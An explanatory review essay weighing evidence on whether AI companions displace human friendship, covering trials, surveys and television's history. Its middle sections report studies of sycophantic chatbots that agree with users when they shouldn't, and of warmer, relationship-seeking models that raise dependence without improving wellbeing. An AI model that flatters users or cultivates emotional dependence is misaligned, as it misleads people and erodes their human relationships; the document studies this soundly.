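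Trammell doubts that being human will, by itself, do much to protect people from competition with AI companions. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Many different drinks each drew away some of its customers, and none had to copy it exactly. AI companions could likewise take a little time from every friendship without replacing any particular friend. Trammell grants that human identity sometimes counts for more, since people still pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch bots. Unlike a soft drink, a friend also notices when someone switches to something else, and may start calling less.

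### When other people stay in

One person's withdrawal can therefore leave others with less company, including people who have never used an AI companion. Imagine a town of 100 people who each go out ten evenings a month. Twenty of them take up AI companions and go out only five times, which lowers the average from ten evenings to nine. The others' friends now decline invitations more often, and the quiz team is short of players. Suppose that each person gives up another half an evening for every evening the average falls.

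The first drop of one evening in the average leads to a further drop of half an evening, then a quarter, and so on, until the average has fallen by two evenings. The eighty people without companions now go out nine times a month instead of ten, and the twenty with companions go out four times. People without companions account for 80 of the 200 evenings out that the town loses each month.

The result depends heavily on the assumed response. If people give up 0.8 of an evening for each evening the average falls, the average drops by five evenings instead of two. If they give up a whole evening or more, the average keeps falling until everyone stays in.

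Dating can be even more affected when people drop out. If a town has fifty single men and fifty single women who all want a partner of the other sex, and ten of the men lose interest, at least ten of the women can't find a partner there, however much they prefer people to AI.

Withdrawal could also make people worse company. Ong worries that those who take every problem to an AI won't develop the skills to handle problems themselves, and adolescents are still learning how to form relationships. Loneliness motivates people to seek out others, so an AI companion that relieves it may also remove that motivation. However, 18% of teenagers in a survey that De Freitas cites used AI companions to practise social interactions, and some may have become easier to talk to.

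People may also respond to empty evenings by looking harder for company. If people in the first town joined a choir, for example, and so added half an evening out for every evening by which the average fell, the average would drop by only two thirds of an evening. Those who still go out would also tend to be the ones who most enjoy it, which might make the evenings better. And the heaviest users of AI companions may have rarely gone out before, since isolation often leads people to an AI. If the twenty in the example had gone out only once a month to begin with, their staying home would have had little effect on the quiz team.

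## What experiments show about preference after using AI

The argument that AI companions erode human relationships assumes that using one changes whom people want to confide in. If the nurse who types to ChatGPT at midnight would still rather talk to a friend the next day, the chatbot has only filled a gap. Surveys can't show whether using a chatbot changes this preference, because people who already like confiding in machines are more likely to start using them. Several teams have therefore randomly assigned people to different conversations and compared what they wanted afterwards.

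### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi and colleagues ran two short experiments with the same design. Participants described a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was an AI or a human. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. After five minutes of texting, participants said whether they would choose an AI companion or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience.

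Of the 529 people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in those who had wanted a human.

Most participants had wanted an AI from the start, which may partly explain what looks like a strong pull towards machines. Shi and colleagues report how many people were in each combination of choice and partner, so readers can easily work out what each group had chosen earlier.

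| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The people who talked to an AI hardly changed their preference as a group. Those who talked to a stranger shifted about 17 points towards preferring humans, which accounts for most of the final gap between the two groups.

One reason may be that participants overestimated how judgemental a stranger would be. They had expected a human to be much more judgemental than an AI, but those who talked to a human rated that person 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected on a seven-point scale. They didn't find the person more supportive than expected, and those who had asked for a human found the person less supportive than they had expected.

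So talking to a person can also make someone more likely to prefer people later, and some of the demand for AI confidants may come from a fear of talking to others that one decent conversation reduces. Outside an experiment, however, nobody arranges that conversation with a stranger, and the AI is always available.

The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. Some people change their answers to such questions for no particular reason, which would pull both groups towards 50%. The AI conversation may therefore have had a larger effect than the table suggests, because its group stayed at 70%. A group that talked to nobody would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one. The question's wording also changed, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". Assignment wasn't perfectly random either, because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the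 AI instead.

After talking to the AI, people's ratings of how supportive an AI could be rose by about a point, including among those who had wanted a human. But the AI outperformed human listeners mainly among people who had asked for an AI. Those who wanted an AI and got one were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who wanted one and got a human. People who wanted a human and got an AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who talked to humans, but they reported no more empathy or enjoyment.

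Software scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from the participants. This supports the suspicion that the AI in Wenger and colleagues' experiments got high ratings partly because the people who picked it already liked AI.

The human listeners were also weak competition for the AI. They were other paid participants who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. A friend who already knew the story could probably have responded better in messages that short.

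### A month of daily conversations

The 28-day trial with OpenAI is better evidence about lasting preferences. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to talk to GPT-4o about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. They could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. Shi and colleagues counted either human option as choosing a human.

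Someone who would tell a sister about a divorce but ask a chatbot about the lawyer's letter could choose both a human and AI, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from two of the three groups.

| Topics | Chose AI, first and last day | Chose a human, first and last day |
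|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The non-personal group is the useful comparison because its members also talked to an AI every day. Compared with them, the personal group moved about 13 points towards AI and 9 points away from humans.

Preferences shifted even when few conversations were personal. Software classified only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% of the personal group's, but the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much. Its drop in choosing humans was smaller than the personal group's and not clearly different from the non-personal group's. People who use a chatbot in the ordinary way may therefore start to treat it as a confidant before they stop confiding in anyone else.

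Even in the personal group, far more people chose a human than AI at the end. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain, because 31.6% of the personal group chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance rarely produces a gap that wide between groups of about 330, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. The difference between the groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences.

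Participants were more likely to choose AI at the end if they had shared more problems in their conversations with it and if it had more often validated their feelings. Those whose AI expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a human. These are only correlations, and someone who was already warming to the AI would probably have told it more and received more sympathy in return.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to making a friend at work. Someone mentions a personal problem to a colleague, gets a kind answer and goes back to that colleague next time, confiding less in others. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger with AI. A colleague is sometimes busy or distracted but AI never is, so after months of talking to it, going back to people may feel like more effort.

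This explanation combines two processes that could have very different consequences. People may learn that an AI listens better than they expected. That change stops once their expectations are accurate, and a good talk with a friend can counteract it. Or people may neglect their friends until they have none left to go back to, which is much harder to reverse. A month is long enough to observe the learning but probably too short for many friendships to lapse.

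### An AI that always agrees

Chatbots often agree with their users when they shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people that tested whether sycophancy affects how users feel about those close to them. Participants thought about their own friends and families, which improves on a comparison with strangers.

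The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 American participants. Most of them had 12 conversations with one of three versions of GPT-4o about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers instructed one version to affirm the user's views, one to stay neutral and one to challenge them. A fourth group used no AI for the study.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The average person with the sycophantic AI leaned towards it more than about 58% of people with the neutral AI leaned towards theirs (Cohen's d = 0.19). People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with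 5.70), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people were comparing others with a more flattering AI. People who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic AI. Another possibility is that the AI made friends and relatives look worse by taking the user's side in quarrels. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people and found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, though twelve conversations might.

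A shorter study suggests how a chatbot could displace a conversation with a friend. In it, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who had used a sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but someone who feels that way may never raise the problem with a friend.

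Users may also seek out flattery. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

The three-week results can't show what using AI does compared with not using it. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and both main findings come from comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The dilemmas also involved choices that might be unwise, where constant agreement would matter most.

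*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a later trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for their earlier answers. In two of the three groups, people also reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than they had been before.

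The third group used an AI that knew about their lives from a questionnaire, and their comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI drawing on questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person, but this explanation is a guess. The trial was also limited because everyone used an AI, leaving no comparison group without one. In addition, the first survey asked about chatbots in general, while the last asked about the one participants had just used for a week, which may explain some of its lead over friends.

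### Wanting it more and enjoying it less

People sometimes keep wanting things they no longer enjoy much, as many smokers do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults. The participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The AI Security Institute reported the same people's past use of AI for emotional purposes.

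The researchers controlled how much the AI behaved like a would-be friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and Kirk and colleagues trained a further list, called a steering vector, that makes replies warmer when the software adds it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state at one stage of its processing, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the AI joked, expressed feelings and talked about itself as though it had a life. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal.

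In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the colder versions more. Participants became sadder each week when that week's conversations ended, and somewhat more so with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warmer AI scored 5.83 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

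Wanting and liking therefore diverged to some extent. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so it may reflect the ending more than growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But this is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that about 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less. The random assignment provides better evidence, since for every 23 people who used a warmer AI instead of a colder one, about one more fell into this category.

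The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants choose at the end whether to leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study of people who had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

None of this shows that people wanted one another less. Kirk and colleagues measured how likely participants were to seek company from an AI, and someone can want more of that without wanting less time with friends. Their results differ on one point from those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood. The two trials used different models and questions, and either could be the reason.

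### What these results can support

The trials make it fairly likely that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to confide in one. The evidence that these conversations also reduce the wish to confide in other people is weaker and comes mainly from the 28-day trial.

Whether people prefer a human to AI depends a lot on which human they have in mind. In the 28-day trial, 82.1% of participants initially chose a human for personal matters, compared with only about a third in the short experiments. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the short experiments offered a stranger, while people in the longer trial could think of a partner, a friend or a therapist.

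All these preferences are also self-reported, and none of the trials tracked whom participants confided in afterwards. Someone who chooses "chatbot" on day 28 may still call a sister the next day. Fang and colleagues' 2025 paper on the 28-day trial covers loneliness and socialising, but these outcomes don't show whom participants confided in.

People who left the trials may have differed from those who stayed. The 28-day trial enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981 (39%), after removing those who skipped tasks, missed surveys or barely used the chatbot. People who disliked confiding in a machine were probably more likely to give up, which would make the average shift look bigger than it was. The trials by Ibrahim et al. and Kirk et al. kept far more of their participants.

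The 28-day trial had no group without AI either, a weakness De Freitas also points out in calling for more rigorous research on whether AI replaces human company. The non-personal group partly makes up for this, because its opinions should also have changed if news about chatbots had changed everyone's that month. But comparing the three groups can't show whether everyday AI use of any kind had a small effect on all of them.

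The longest trials used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024 and are much less capable than today's systems. The short experiments had similar results with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so the basic effect doesn't seem to depend on one model, though its size might. Better memory and conversation could strengthen the effect, and an AI that agrees less could weaken it. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behavior increased steadily across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that people in their trial found most appealing.

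### Whether the shift would level off

Shi and colleagues say that preferences might move only so far, with most people still preferring humans, or might go on moving until some people never want human support. Their published figures fit both outcomes. Suppose that each month a share a of the people who don't choose AI start to, and a share b of those who do choose it stop. If x is the share who choose AI now, then next month's share is:

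x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a

The share stops changing when it reaches a/(a + b). Many combinations of a and b would produce the rise from 31.6% to about 43% in the personal group, but they give very different final shares.

| Start choosing AI each month | Stop choosing AI each month | After one month | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| 20% | 7% | 43% | 73% | 74% |
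| 30% | 28% | 43% | 52% | 52% |

The number of people who stop preferring other people matters most, but it can't be determined from the net change after one month. Shi and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, so their data could show how many switched in each direction. But those rates might not stay constant. The shift would slow as the novelty wears off, while people whose friendships lapse would be less likely to switch back.

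In the other trials, the effects tended to level off. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted over the three weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that people settled within about a week on how far they saw their AI as a friend or a tool, and that the extra appeal of a warm AI faded. This is what would happen if people were mostly learning what the AI could do. It seems reasonable to expect the direct effect of a given AI on a given user to flatten within months. A better AI could then restart the process, and the slower effects of neglected friendships would add to the direct effect.

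For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users' views of it had begun to move closer to their views of their own companions. People who lose or leave one AI companion may therefore take to another fairly quickly, though the study didn't test whether they would turn to people instead.

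### What a decisive study would measure

A better trial would run for at least a year and include a group that doesn't use AI for personal matters. Few people would agree to avoid chatbots for that long, so researchers might have to pay existing users to take breaks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the study ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

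That discrepancy is a good reason to record what people do. Participants could note whom they told each time something upsetting happened, and whether a friend had been free to listen. Without the second answer, researchers would again confuse a preference for AI with a lack of anyone else to talk to. Researchers could also ask participants' friends whether they were hearing from the participants less. The surveys should name particular people, such as a partner or closest friend, and should ask participants after a break from AI whether they were glad their habits had changed.

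Such a trial would have to be large. If 80% of people without AI choose a friend for personal matters, detecting a fall to 75% would require about 1,100 people in each group at the end, by the usual statistical standards. If the trial lost as many participants as the 28-day trial did, researchers would have to enrol roughly 2,800 per group.

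## Whether AI takes the place of time with people, and for whom

People can change whom they say they would confide in without changing how often they see their friends, and they can still prefer friends while seeing less of them every year. Researchers therefore also need to know how people spend their time, and they have two rival predictions about this.

AI may displace human contact by taking time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to a person. It may also supplement human contact. A chat might ease someone's loneliness enough for them to face a party, give them practice at difficult conversations, or help them finish their paperwork in time to meet a friend. Both could be happening. The nurse's midnight chats with ChatGPT may take nothing away from friends, but that would change if the habit spread to the bus ride home, when a friend would have answered a call.

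### The case that AI adds to human company

A short chat with an AI companion can ease loneliness about as well as a chat with a stranger. De Freitas attributes this mainly to users feeling heard, which psychologists usually treat as something only other people provide. Earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that any other technology reliably reduced loneliness.

Whether that relief leads people to see more of their friends or less is unclear, because the experiments measured only how they felt afterwards.

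There is more direct evidence on whether practising with a chatbot helps people interact with each other. Axios reports a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with Noora, a specialised chatbot. They developed empathy skills that carried over to their interactions with people, as the supplement view predicts. But Noora's designers built it to help people practise for human company, whereas apps such as Replika are meant to offer a relationship with the chatbot itself.

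Some users may also have little human support for an AI to replace. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. About 90% of them were lonely, a far higher share than in comparable groups of students. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study can't show what would have happened to them without the app, but if even a few of these accounts are right, the benefit was very large.

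*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), a study of social media posts and 18 interviews, reports that users described both practicing for social life and withdrawing from it in the interviews. Users' posts focused more on other people but also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

### Two weeks without AI

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from people who mostly used AI for work. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran their trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it for anything social. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

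The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because the one-day comparison group also had to give up AI, participants' expectations were less likely to explain the results.

| Outcome over the two weeks | Difference from the one-day group, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
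|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

The effect on loneliness is small. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations means the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. But the social changes grew during the trial. The gap in time spent socialising widened by about 0.024 standard deviations a day, or roughly 0.3 over the two weeks, so the average understates the final gap.

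People who gave up AI had more contact with others, and their working hours didn't change significantly. These results count against the idea that AI frees up time for friends, because if it did, people who gave it up should have worked longer and seen less of others. But the trial didn't measure output, so they may have got less done, and two weeks may be too short for unfinished work to lengthen their hours.

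When participants in the two-week group described their social lives during the trial, 41.5% of the answers mentioned an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. Nearly a fifth of the answers described seeking more contact with people. In 7.7%, participants said outright that they had gone to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues.

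Someone who rings their mother for a recipe may only want the recipe, but they both get a conversation too. AI can therefore reduce contact between people without changing whom anyone prefers, just by being a quicker way to get things they used to ask one another for. The trial's figures cover only the participants, so they don't include any effect on people like the mother.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the size of the drop didn't depend on how many hours a day they used ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more of what they do. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in ways unrelated to routine.

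Two weeks after the trial, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They may have kept up the contacts they had revived. They may also have felt pleased with themselves, since they now reported more competence and autonomy, and neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. Or they may still have been using AI less, as they reported, though their ChatGPT records didn't clearly confirm it.

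Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing, either during the trial or at the follow-up. People may need longer than two weeks to benefit from seeing others more. The annoyance of losing a useful tool could also have cancelled out some of the pleasure of seeing them.

The participants were also unusual. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on AI would probably refuse that offer. People who already felt they used AI too much might accept it gladly, and they may have had more to gain from stopping than the average user.

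About 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the difference in dropout. They had planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a trial that size finds a significant effect of 0.10, the true effect is often smaller, because an estimate that chance had lowered would not have been significant. But about a fifth of the two-week group who finished the trial broke the rules at least once, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

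### Following companion users over time

The long-term studies of people who use AI for company do not randomly assign people to use it. They follow what people choose to do, and lonely people are more likely to choose a chatbot. Loneliness may therefore cause chatbot use rather than result from it, a problem known as reverse causation.

Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use an AI companion that has no effect on anyone. There are then 60 lonely users and 80 who aren't lonely, so about 43% of users are lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else. If the app instead cured the loneliness of ten users, 36% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would make the app look harmful.

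Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships.

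In human relationships, self-disclosure usually goes with closeness and wellbeing. Among people who mainly wanted something other than companionship from a chatbot, those more willing to share personal matters with it had slightly higher wellbeing (0.08 higher per standard deviation of willingness in the researchers' statistical model). Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to share had lower wellbeing (0.30 lower per standard deviation).

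Confiding in a chatbot may fail to help because it has nothing of its own to confide in return, but people in distress also have more to disclose. Zhang and colleagues analysed chats donated by 237 users and found that 60.8% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. The chatbot probably didn't cause that person's unhappiness. The result about disclosure also rests on only about 130 people, and it was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead.

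Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) states that some people felt lonelier after opening up to chatbots. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone becoming lonelier, and they write that the survey can't establish cause.

Repeated surveys are better because they can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and were surveyed four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

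The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

The two results are compatible if chatbots make people feel more alone in the short term without causing them to lose many relationships, at least within a year. The broader measure may also respond too slowly to pick up a change that has just begun. Or the first result could be a fluke, since the analyses were exploratory and Folk and Dunn urge caution about them. Even if chatbot use rises before isolation does, it may not be the cause. A man whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel most isolated in June,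 when his wife moves out.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. People who used the app intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, whatever their original reasons for using it.

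The same study provides the most direct evidence that companions displace human contact. At the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Once the researchers accounted for this time, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant, which is consistent with displacement.

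Other explanations could also produce this result, because the researchers asked about time in person only at the second survey. A woman whose closest friends moved away in the spring might see fewer people by autumn and talk to a chatbot more as a result. The long-term differences were also tiny. Someone who had used the app one standard deviation more intensively at the start had wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through their continued use. The people who returned also weren't typical, as they tended to have been less happy and to have used the app less at the start. Most of those who didn't return had left the recruitment site.

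One trial of AI conversation measured social life and used random assignment, which removes reverse causation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same 981 people whose stated preferences shifted in the 28-day trial. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's form (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the topics people discussed. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

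Personal conversations changed whom people said they would confide in, but did not detectably change how much they socialised. A new preference may take more than a month to affect how much someone socialises, or people may have acted on it only in small ways, such as not telling a friend about a worry when they met for dinner.

This finding doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, because the 28-day trial had no group without AI and so couldn't have detected a drop in social time that affected all participants. The trial is also a weak test of companion apps. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that it used ChatGPT, which OpenAI hadn't tuned for emotional support, and excluded anyone under 18.

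Fang and colleagues reported that participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. But the researchers didn't assign the extra time, so this comparison, like the surveys, can't show whether the extra use caused the difference.

### Connected and isolated users

Averages could also hide opposite effects on different people. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, argue this in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. SmarterArticles summarises their model as one in which the rich get richer. In this model, people with close families and plenty of friends use a companion to rehearse a hard conversation or to cope until a friend is free, while people without those ties use it in place of human company. The second group then gets less practice with people, and their social skills decline,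 which the researchers call "social deskilling".

The paper presents a framework based on existing studies and reports no new trial. It uses an idea from safety science, that harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up, and describes weak regulation as the most urgent gap. It claims that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from AI and that they fare worse when they do. Researchers can check these two claims separately.

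The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell chatbots personal things. Folk and Dunn found a similar pattern over time using a broader measure, and the lonely students on Replika also fit this pattern.

But isolation explains only a little of who uses companions. About 12% of users named companionship as their main purpose, and a person whose social network was one standard deviation smaller was about three percentage points more likely to do so. Network size had no clear link to how intensively people used the app, or to how much of their donated chat history involved companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use it mainly for companionship.

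The second claim has much weaker support. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger for people with small networks, and found no sign that it was. Companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing whether people had large or small networks, and the data fit a model with no difference in the strength of that link between six and seven times better than a model with one. On this evidence, companions don't make up for a lack of friends, but they don't seem to hurt people with few friends more than anyone else.

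Overall use gives a still more awkward result. Stanford reports that intense chatbot use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. The paper's statistical model implies something different. If n is how far a person's network is above or below average, in standard deviations, then the change in wellbeing that goes with one standard deviation of more intense use is:

0.25 − 0.11n

The association between intensity of use and wellbeing is 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation above. More intense use therefore went with higher wellbeing for both, and more so for the person with fewer friends.

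Zhang and colleagues take the same figures as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of friendship, because the gap in wellbeing between people with large and small networks was narrower among heavy users. The figures fit equally well with chatbots partly making up for having few friends. They also fit with cheerful people giving higher scores on everything, including how attached they felt to their chatbots, which was part of the measure of how intensely people used them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

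An experiment could, but it would need many more people than Zhao and colleagues had. If researchers split a trial's participants into a connected half and an isolated half, each half gives a less precise estimate than the whole group, and comparing the two combines both uncertainties. Detecting a difference between the halves as big as the average effect would take about four times as many participants, or 2,500 instead of 625.

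The claim about deskilling is even harder to assess, because none of the companion studies here tested people's social skills over a period of years. The Noora study shows that talking to an AI can improve those skills, at least when the AI is built for that purpose. Its participants were autistic adults, who often find conversation with other people difficult, so the study also suggests that practice can help people who don't already have full social lives. De Freitas cites a national survey in which a third of teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. Some of the talks with parents that they avoided would have gone well, and others badly.

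Connected people may lose more time with others than isolated people do, because they spend more to begin with. If AI replaced a tenth of everyone's social time, someone who spends ten hours a week with friends would lose an hour, and someone who spends one hour would lose six minutes. The connected person can probably spare the hour. For an isolated person, the larger loss may be a friendship that never forms, which a study that counts hours with existing friends would not measure.

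Isolated people also differ in how much company they could still find. An AI probably takes little time with others away from a housebound woman of 85 whose friends have died, and it may be her only conversation on days when nobody visits. A shy student in the first week of university lives on a corridor full of people who don't know anyone either. That student could lose much more by spending an evening with a companion app, because the others will have made their friends by spring.

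## What television, the internet and smartphones did to social life

AI companions are too new for anyone to know how ten years with one affects a person's friendships. Television, the internet and smartphones have been around longer. Critics warned that each would keep people apart, and researchers have since checked some of those warnings.

Lonely people may be more likely to use these technologies, as they may be with AI companions, so the best studies compare places where access differed by chance, for example because a mountain blocked a signal. Even these studies mostly measure what people did, and few measure whether people still wanted company as much as before.

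### Television in Java and Brazil

In rural Java, mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others in the same district. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) used this to compare more than 600 villages. Villages with good reception had been fairly similar to those with poor reception before private television arrived, so later differences in their social lives probably came from broadcasting.

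For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. Places with good television reception usually had good radio reception too, so Olken couldn't separate their effects. The village also had about 7% fewer social groups, or roughly a dozen of the 179 in an average village. The typical adult took part in about 4% fewer types of social activity over three months. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and informal savings groups were among the groups that declined most, and people didn't compensate with more informal gatherings.

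Olken's second comparison used the spread of private television. Until 1993, most of Indonesia had a single government channel, and private stations then reached some areas but not others. Each additional channel lowered the chance that a person took part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result more credible.

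People in villages with better reception also said they trusted others less. This suggests television did more than use up time, though people may still want to be with those they trust less. The practical damage seems to have been slight. Fewer villagers came to meetings about a local road project, but just as many spoke, and officials stole no more of the money.

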